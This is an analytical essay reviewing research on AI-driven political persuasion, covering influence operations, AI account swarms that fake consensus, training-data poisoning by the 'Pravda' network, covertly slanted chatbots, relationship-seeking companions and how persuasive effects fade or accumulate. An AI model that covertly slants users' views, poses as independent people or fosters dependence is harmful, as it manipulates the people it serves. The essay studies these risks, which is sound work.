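An influence operation can use AI to publish more posts without reaching more people. For example, if it published 10,000 posts a month instead of 1,000 but its accounts still had the same 5,000 followers, those followers could read only so many posts, and the rest would go unread. Even if views rose, they might come from automated accounts or from people who follow the operation because they already agree with it.

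Russia's 2016 Twitter operation shows that total reach can be misleading. Its posts reached many people, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues caution against calling the operation a failure, because it also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. The same caution applies to the China-linked posts. An operation that pushes left-wing readers further left and right-wing readers further right can increase polarization without changing average opinion.

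Volume can still matter when most stories reach few people, because an operation that tries ten times as many has more chances that one will spread. Some operations also seem to write for machines rather than people. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get its claims into the data that companies use to train language models so that chatbots will repeat them. If that is the aim, the network's success depends on how chatbots answer people's questions, and visitor counts reveal almost nothing about it.

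### Simon and Altay's argument about 2024

Before 2024, when many countries held elections, some commentators predicted that AI would flood voters with persuasive falsehoods. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that this didn't happen and was never likely. They break the prediction into premises and question each one.

The prediction assumes that AI will produce more misinformation than reliable information. Simon and Altay say this is difficult to measure, because honest uses of AI, such as helping journalists summarise documents, are harder to see than fakes. They accept the assumption for the sake of argument.

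It also assumes that the misinformation will reach people, which they regard as the main obstacle. People have limited time, and most rely on a few news sources they trust. The internet already contains more falsehoods than anyone could read, and most go unnoticed. The small group of people who consume a lot of misinformation look for it because it suits their views. On this account, demand for misinformation limits its reach, and AI only increases the supply.

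Finally, the prediction assumes that the misinformation will persuade those it reaches. Against this, Simon and Altay cite the near-zero effects of campaign advertising in field experiments and a combined analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. The analysis found that people are good at telling true news from false, and that when they err, they are more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones.

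Simon and Altay extend this argument to AI companions. The essayist who worried about companions in 2021 assumed that partners and close friends change each other's politics. Simon and Altay reply that couples mostly agree because people choose partners with similar views, and that there is little evidence that partners persuade each other. They see no reason to expect a chatbot to persuade someone whose spouse can't in years of conversation. This objection is reasonable, but a spouse doesn't usually try to change the other's vote, and can't produce relevant facts on any subject in seconds.

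AI seems to have played a small part in the misinformation recorded during the 2024 elections. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation during the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. AI was involved in about 6% of the American election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked, and in less than 1% of what fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms worldwide. Misleading posts more often used old methods, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Many of the AI items weren't meant to deceive, as campaigns also used AI for jokes, memes and translation.

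Simon and Altay add that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, it would probably have left traces, such as results that differed from the polls. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects in 2024 but not subtler ones, and say much better data are needed.

### What the 2024 record leaves open

The counts of AI-generated content are lower limits. Fact-checkers can often recognise a fake video, but they can't tell from a paragraph of political argument whether a language model wrote it. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment were exposed to AI comments for four months without raising concerns that AI had written them. Most of the counts also cover only false or misleading content, so they would miss a chatbot that persuaded people with accurate facts, as chatbots mostly did in the survey experiments.

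Effects large enough to matter could also have escaped notice. Polls often miss an election result by two or three points, so they can't detect a half-point shift caused by AI, which could decide a close election. In Slovakia, a fake audio recording suggesting that the pro-European candidate was planning electoral fraud spread widely two days before the 2023 election, which that candidate lost. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling better explain both the recording's popularity and the result. They may be right, but nobody can observe how the election would have gone without the recording, and the vote totals are consistent with it having no effect or shifting the vote by a point.

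That uncertainty isn't evidence that AI had a hidden effect. Careful observers found no sign of the disaster predicted for the 2024 elections, which is strong evidence against AI having swung elections by many points, but very little evidence against it having moved some of them slightly.

AI has also changed since then, which weakens some of Simon and Altay's premises more than others. In experiments from 2024, AI messages were about as persuasive as human ones, but by 2026 chatbots were more persuasive than champion debaters. Chatbot use has also grown. Simon and Altay cite a survey of several countries, published in 2024, in which 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. In the American poll from May 2026, 15% of voters planned to ask a chatbot about politics. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with the overall growth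 in use.

Better models have done less to make it easier to reach people who aren't interested. The Wisconsin chatbot was newer than anything campaigns had in 2024, and about 1% of voters answered it. Simon and Altay's main obstacle to unsolicited persuasion therefore remained in 2026. Their argument is weaker for people who go to a chatbot themselves. They acknowledge that an AI company could slant its own system, but expect that all but the subtlest attempts would be noticed and cause a backlash.

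### AI swarms and false consensus

The swarm article describes a way to influence people who would never agree to a political conversation. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying their language, and adapt to how people respond. A swarm needs little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

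The main danger they see is a false impression of consensus. Suppose 40 residents are arguing on a local forum about a new housing development, with 20 on each side. Someone adds 30 AI accounts that oppose it, each with its own history, style and reasons. Other residents now see 50 people against and 20 in favour, because they mistake one person's judgement for 30 independent ones. If they take their neighbours' views as a guide, some will change their minds or stop arguing, even though no single comment was especially persuasive.

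Because the accounts join discussions that people are already reading, this mechanism avoids some of Simon and Altay's objections. It doesn't require people to trust an unfamiliar news source or to want misinformation. Schroeder and colleagues also think the failure of Russia's 2016 operation is a poor guide to what AI could do. People ran that operation by hand, which limited how much they could post and how quickly they could learn what worked. AI could test many versions of a message, keep the successful ones and stay active in a community for years.

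But Schroeder and colleagues are describing what swarms could do. They call the harms conditional and don't report a case in which a swarm measurably changed public opinion. They have separate evidence that language models can persuade in experiments, that AI agents can coordinate, and that people pay attention to what others seem to think. The Zurich experiment also showed that AI accounts can go unnoticed on a busy forum, although researchers were checking every comment. Nobody yet knows how large the effect is when all of these are combined.

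A swarm would still need an audience, and Russia's posts mostly reached a small group of heavy users. False consensus should work best on questions where people have no firm view and look to others for guidance, such as the housing development. It should work less well in a presidential election, where most voters know which side they are on and expect half the country to disagree. Schroeder and colleagues add that people may become more sceptical of what they read online, or move to smaller groups and news outlets they trust.

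Simon and Altay point out that platforms often detect and publicise large influence operations. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody can count the operations platforms miss. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search continuously for accounts that behave in suspiciously coordinated ways, regardless of what they say, and to let outsiders audit the results. That way, no company or government would have to decide what is true. However, real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar messages, and a swarm of AI-run accounts could learn to imitate them.

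Exposing fake accounts can also do harm, because people who know that a forum contains them may suspect real users whose opinions they dislike. Some operators of fake accounts might welcome exposure for this reason. After the Zurich experiment came to light, Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people. A forum loses much of its value when its members lose that trust, even if the fake accounts never changed anyone's views on the topics discussed.

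## Whether repeated messages add up to more than one message

Suppose a party's chatbot holds one conversation with each of a million voters, while a companion app holds a hundred with each of 10,000 users, so both hold a million conversations. If the party's conversations raise support among those voters by 10 percentage points, the party gains 100,000 supporters, whether or not a second conversation would have added anything. The app can gain at most 10,000 supporters because it has only 10,000 users. How close it gets to that limit depends on accumulation, the extra opinion change that further messages on the same side produce in the same person.

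Suppose a rival party talks to the same million voters and argues the opposite. The first party's gain may vanish, even though each conversation worked as well as it would have in an experiment. People who say that AI messages "add up" may therefore mean that one message reaches many people, that many messages move one person further, or that some effect remains after both sides have spoken. An experiment with a single conversation helps to estimate the gain from reaching many people, but it can't show the other two effects.

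Katharina Reinecke of the University of Washington is a senior author of the experiments on chatbots with a hidden slant. In PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, Reinecke asked, if a few minutes have a strong effect, "what happens when people interact with them for years?" The answer depends partly on how fast each effect fades, because a shift in a person's views can't add to the effect of the next conversation if it is gone by then.

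### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

After about a month, between a third and a little over half of AI's immediate effect remains.

| Experiment | Subject | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Benefits for immigrants without legal status (US) | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* | Political issues (UK) | One month | 36% to 42% |
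| Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates (US) | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Ten policies (UK) | Five to ten months | 14% |

The figure for the presidential candidates comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. The 57% is an average over three questions, but on the tuition question alone, a little under 40% of the effect remained. The three experiments with a follow-up after about a month therefore agree more closely than they appear to in the table.

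AI's effects don't seem to last much longer than those of other kinds of persuasion. In Chen and colleagues' study, a video of a human advocate kept 56% of its effect, almost the same as the chatbot. In the 2026 experiments, AI kept 14% and the human persuaders 5%, but both figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effects fade faster, though they had some reason to expect it. AI's long, quick replies leave people little time to think of objections, and in earlier research, opinions that people had examined less closely tended not to last.

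The fading seems to slow down over time. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, only 14% would be left after a little over two months, yet 14% was left when most participants had waited about ten months. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. However, *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with a similar pattern, in which the effect of newspaper opinion articles halved over ten days and then held steady for up to a month. Most of the shift a conversation produces may therefore fade quickly, while a small part lasts.

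Two smaller studies report more durable effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a milder judgement if the rating was above the midpoint, and for a harsher one if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned for the follow-up, the ratings the chatbot had tried to lower averaged 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 just afterwards and 6.81 two weeks later.

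This chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings also tend to drift when people answer the same question again. Teng and colleagues report that this drift doesn't explain their result. Their data support the claim that the effect hadn't noticeably faded over the two weeks, but not their description of it as growing, because the further change was well within what chance could produce.

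*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, followed people for 18 weeks after GPT-3.5 had argued with them about free trade or a legal market in kidneys. Most of the changes lasted a week. By the seventh week only arguments told as stories still had an effect, although the average change across all kinds of argument was still present at the end. Few people hear much about kidney markets in an ordinary month, so these opinions would have met less opposition than opinions about a presidential candidate do.

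### A simple model of repetition

A small calculation shows why persistence alone doesn't settle the matter. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose one conversation moves a person's opinion by *e* points, and a share *r* of any shift survives until the next conversation. If every conversation is equally effective, the total shift just after the *n*th is:

*e*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

If each conversation has an effect of 10 points and 40% of the total shift survives until the next conversation a month later, 4 points remain when the second conversation begins. The second adds 10, which makes 14. A month later, 5.6 of those points remain, and the third conversation brings the total to 15.6. The total grows by less each time because a larger shift loses more points each month. The last column of the table shows what happens if every conversation after the first has only half the effect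 of the first, perhaps because the person has already heard the best arguments.

| Conversation | Shift if all have full force (points) | Shift if later ones have half force (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 14 | 9 |
| Third | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Limit | 16.7 | 8.3 |

If each later conversation has half the force of the first, repetition maintains the shift without enlarging it, which can still decide a vote. Someone who had only the first conversation would have less than one point of the shift left after three months, while someone who kept talking to the chatbot would never fall much below three. An experiment that measured opinions only immediately after the first and tenth conversations would show no accumulation, and it would not show that repetition had kept the shift from fading.

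When contact is more frequent, it is hard to believe that each message has as much effect as the first. If 40% of an effect survives a month, about 80% survives a week. If every weekly conversation had the full effect, the total shift would level off at more than 50 points, enough to move someone from the middle of the scale to the end. Millions of people get slanted political material every week, and most don't move nearly that far, so later messages must usually have less effect.

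The model also assumes that opinion shifts fade at a constant rate, which the follow-up after five to ten months contradicts. If 14% of each 10-point shift is close to permanent, ten conversations that each have their full effect could leave a lasting shift of 14 points. If the later conversations only restore what the first one did, the lasting shift would be about 1.4 points. This lasting shift is the main concern with years of contact with a slanted assistant, but no experiment has tested whether the lasting effects of separate conversations add up.

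### Experiments with two messages

Baum and colleagues tested whether the effects of partisan news accumulate. In November 2017, 7,393 Americans took the first of three weekly surveys. Some read an article in favour of legalising marijuana from MSNBC, a liberal channel, some read one against it from Fox News, a conservative channel, and others read about grocery shopping. The Fox article made people's views on marijuana more conservative by 0.139 standard deviations. Two weeks later the effect was 0.217, so it had at least not faded, though people could choose another article in the second week and some may have reinforced the effect through their choice. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

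Two further experiments in 2021 tested views on breaking up large technology companies, without a second article that could complicate the result. An MSNBC video clip raised the number of companies that people wanted to break up, out of nine, by 0.49. A week later the effect was 0.23. The effect of an opposing Fox clip shrank from 0.31 companies to 0.11, which could be chance. The effect of even a brief static message can therefore last a week, though it fades about as fast as the AI experiments would lead one to expect, or somewhat faster.

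The first experiment by Baum and colleagues was too small to show much about whether the effects of articles accumulate. It included 1,194 people whose articles the researchers assigned in both weeks, divided among nine combinations with at most 148 people in each. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from 5.9 times the effect of one to 4.6 times its size in the opposite direction. The researchers calculated that, even if a second article added as much as the first, an adequate test would need 33,083 people with the same design, or 11,028 with only three groups. They think the second article probably adds less, in which case a test would need even more people. They conclude that experiments can't realistically answer the question.

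This pessimism applies more to articles than to chatbots. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about 2.6 times as much as the Fox article. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the three-group design would need only about 1,600 people if a second conversation added as much as the first. If the conversations were a month apart and most of the first effect had faded, as in the model, the gain would be smaller and the test would need about 10,000 people. AI persuasion researchers could run a test that large, since the experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* had more than 42,000 participants in total.

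Earlier studies with two messages mostly suggest that the second is weaker. Baum and colleagues describe an experiment by Matthew Levendusky in which people read editorials that agreed with their politics. Two rounds of reading polarised them more than one, but the second round added less than the first. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese found that repeating the same slant on a news story had no more effect than one exposure. One explanation is that a message persuades mostly by introducing something people hadn't considered, which it can do only once. People who heard an argument before the experiment may not respond even to the experiment's first message.

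AI may also be poor at reinforcing what people already think. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried to weaken or strengthen existing attitudes and succeeded only in weakening them. If that is right, an assistant that keeps agreeing with its user might add little certainty, however often they talk. This seems at odds with the concern that agreeable chatbots make people steadily more confident, but an experiment in two waves is a short test of that.

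### Months and years of partisan media

Television offers evidence about much longer exposure. Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month, and the viewers learned new facts and moderated their attitudes. Such viewers would be expected to resist CNN, so the experiment is good evidence that sustained contact with an opposing source can have an effect. But no group watched CNN only once, so the experiment didn't measure how much the last week of viewing added to the first. The viewers may also have changed because they watched less Fox during the month.

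Other experiments with repeated exposure found less. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied people's real consumption of partisan media and found little evidence of lasting polarisation, according to Baum and colleagues. *Tu crois que c'est vrai* (2025), a French work on fake news, lists two social media experiments. In one, 17,635 Americans received content from the opposing political side. They came to dislike the other party less, but their political opinions didn't change. In the other, people followed an automated Twitter account that reposted messages from the opposing side. Republicans came to hold their original views more strongly, while Democrats showed no significant change. Repeated messages can therefore also move people away from the views they promote, at least when the messages come from sources those people dislike.

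Observational studies of cable news, which compare places or people with more and less access to a channel, find larger effects than these experiments. One estimated that Fox News's launch led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. *Tu crois que c'est vrai* reports that the channel's effects grew steadily between 2004 and 2016 before levelling off. Accumulation would produce this pattern, but Fox's programmes, audience and rivals also changed over those years.

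Baum and colleagues note that such data are hard to reconcile with the small effects of single exposures, and that the data often can't show whether a channel changes its viewers or people who are already changing choose the channel. Besides selection and accumulation, the gap may arise because a year of Fox is a different treatment from one Fox article repeated 300 times. A survey experiment tests one article on one subject, while a news channel covers every subject, determines which of them seem important, and takes up hours that its viewers might have spent with a source that disagrees.

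Television advertising is closer to true repetition, and its combined effect is small. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti studied American elections from 2004 to 2012 and estimated, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai*, that seeing about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other widened the gap between their vote shares by about half a point. Turnout hardly changed overall. In survey experiments, a single presidential advertisement moved vote intention by roughly 0.7 points. Twenty-two advertisements evidently don't have 22 times the effect of one, and they may not have more effect than a single advertisement that people have to watch.

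Some of the 22 showings presumably played when no one was watching. The half-point could also come from a change in who voted rather than a change of mind. The results of Acronym's campaign against Trump suggest this, since its 754 showings per voter moved turnout in each party by less than half a point. Whatever effect repetition has for advertisers, it is far below the figures in the table's full-force column.

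### Repeated conversations with AI

The longest series of openly argumentative AI conversations so far comes from Italy. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 adults discuss one topic with the same language model once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. The topic was climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety. In each session, participants first wrote at least 50 words about their position, then exchanged ten messages with the AI. Early in the conversation, the website offered them ready-made replies that questioned what the AI had said.

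After each session, participants rated how convinced they were of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. Most people's ratings changed little from week to week, typically by about 10 points out of 100. Those who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. Many still reported that the conversations had changed their opinions to a moderate or fairly large extent, and people who trusted AI more at the start reported larger changes.

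The study's design can't fully support the claim in its title. The researchers describe no group that talked about something else, so a steady rating could mean that the AI had no effect or that it stopped a conviction from drifting. No group had only one conversation, so the study can't show what the other three added. Participants also reported their own opinion change, and people are poor judges of how much a chatbot has influenced them. The 770 participants came only from those who finished, and of the 2,545 people invited, 814 completed all four sessions. The data may have more lasting value than the findings. *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes the data collection, argues that repeated conversations probably affect trust, certainty and opinion to different degrees, and other researchers can now look for such differences in more than 30,000 turns of conversation.

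Kalla's experiment had the control groups that the Italian one lacked. Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot moved attitudes by about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation. We would expect a larger effect if small nudges readily built up. But the users seldom raised the relevant subject, so the chatbot may have had only a few chances to persuade them. The experiment is strong evidence that persuasive effects don't build up quickly in everyday use, but only weak evidence about people who discuss politics with an assistant every day.

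Additional claims may also have diminishing returns within a single conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to short replies, it made about two thirds fewer factual claims but lost less than a third of its persuasive effect. If later claims add less than earlier ones, a fourth conversation on the same policy probably adds less than the first.

### Trust, memory and suspicion

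AI could avoid some of the limits on repeated advertising. Campaigns repeat an advertisement because making a new one costs money. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can skip the arguments that failed and bring up facts the person hasn't heard. If persuasion depends on new information, later conversations should lose less of their effect than repeated advertisements do. The advantage would be greatest on subjects with plenty of material or frequent news.

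The user's own memory may also matter. In the Waterloo thesis, people who vividly remembered talking to the AI had changed their attitudes more, but accurate memory of its argument made no difference. People might keep the impression of a good conversation after forgetting what was said, and each new conversation with a familiar assistant could revive that impression. But the thesis found only a correlation, and people may have remembered the conversation vividly because the AI had persuaded them.

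Companion AIs could provide the repeated exposure that campaigns struggle to buy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hale and Summerfield, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, people's wish to keep using a relationship-seeking AI diverged from how much they enjoyed it, a pattern researchers associate with dependence. People became most attached to an AI that was moderately, rather than extremely, relationship-seeking. Users also came to see such an AI as more like a friend and less like a tool, but four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health.

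Another trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. When the researchers assigned personal topics, about 43% of the conversations involved emotional support. The researchers report that these conversations changed people's preferences about turning to an AI for support, even when people hadn't chosen to have them. Neither trial tested whether an AI could change people's politics, but they suggest that an AI can get people to come back, which increases the number of exposures. We don't yet know whether a friend-like AI is also more persuasive each time, and the limited influence of spouses on how people vote is a reason to doubt it.

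Repeated use of a chatbot might build trust and amplify its persuasive effect, or it might make customers sceptical. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) raises both possibilities, but it tested a chatbot that promoted sponsored e-books during only one shopping session. The quiz experiment offers some evidence for scepticism, since Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank as people became less willing to follow its wrong advice. Voters can seldom check political claims against a definitive answer, so they would notice a pattern of wrong advice more slowly, if at all.

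People seem to become suspicious when they see a motive, rather than simply because they are talking to a machine. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot tell half the people it talked to that it was human, and it was no more persuasive with that half than with the rest. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning can reduce an AI's influence if people receive it before the AI tries to change their views.

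*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested how much a warning of political bias weakens a chatbot's persuasion. After the chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first received a strong message that the AI was politically biased, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The study's later version, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, reports that the message also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. This second effect may matter more for accumulation, because the warning left most of the conversation's effect in place, while people who don't come back have no further conversations.

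Warnings did not protect people who used a biased writing assistant, perhaps because a suggested phrase doesn't feel like an attempt to persuade. A subtle slant can continue for months without raising suspicion, but its effect was close to zero in the only long trial of this approach. Open argument has a large effect each time, but it also gives the listener a reason to become wary.

### When both sides send messages

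Competition changes the result more than any plausible amount of accumulation. The earlier model assumed an effect of 10 points, with 40% surviving each month. If we add an equally persuasive opponent and both sides talk to the same person at the same time, their effects cancel and the person's opinion doesn't change, however often they repeat this. If they take turns, with one conversation a month, opinion is 10 points toward the first side after the first conversation, 6 toward the second side after the next, and 7.6 toward the first side after the third. It settles into a swing of about 7 points in each direction. Whoever speaks last before the vote has the advantage, so both sides have a reason to wait, and if both do, their effects cancel again.

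Research on people gives some support to the idea that opposing messages cancel out, though real arguments don't subtract this neatly. Baum and colleagues cite work by Dennis Chong and James Druckman suggesting that opposing arguments over time can undo each other's effect. In the AI experiments on conspiracy theories, a later correction could also reverse a deceptive chatbot's effect. The outcome then depends on the difference between the two sides' effects. If one side had AI and the other had the human persuaders from the 2026 experiments, and each held one conversation with every voter, simple subtraction would give the AI side a lead of 5.6 points at first and 1.5 points some months later. That lead would disappear if both sides had equal access to AI.

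Even if campaigns have equal access to AI, they may not compete on equal terms. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if all campaigns depend on the same few models, the companies that control them could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Campaigns also reach different people. If each party's chatbot talks mainly to its own supporters, few people hear both sides, and the messages could move the parties further apart without changing average opinion.

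Opposing messages cancel out least reliably when one of them comes from an assistant that someone uses every day. Two campaigns can answer each other because each can see roughly what the other is saying. Neither can see a slant in a private conversation, and the user may not notice it either. Rival assistants with different slants would balance out only across the whole population, since most people are unlikely to ask several of them the same political question. A person who keeps asking only one would still hear one side.
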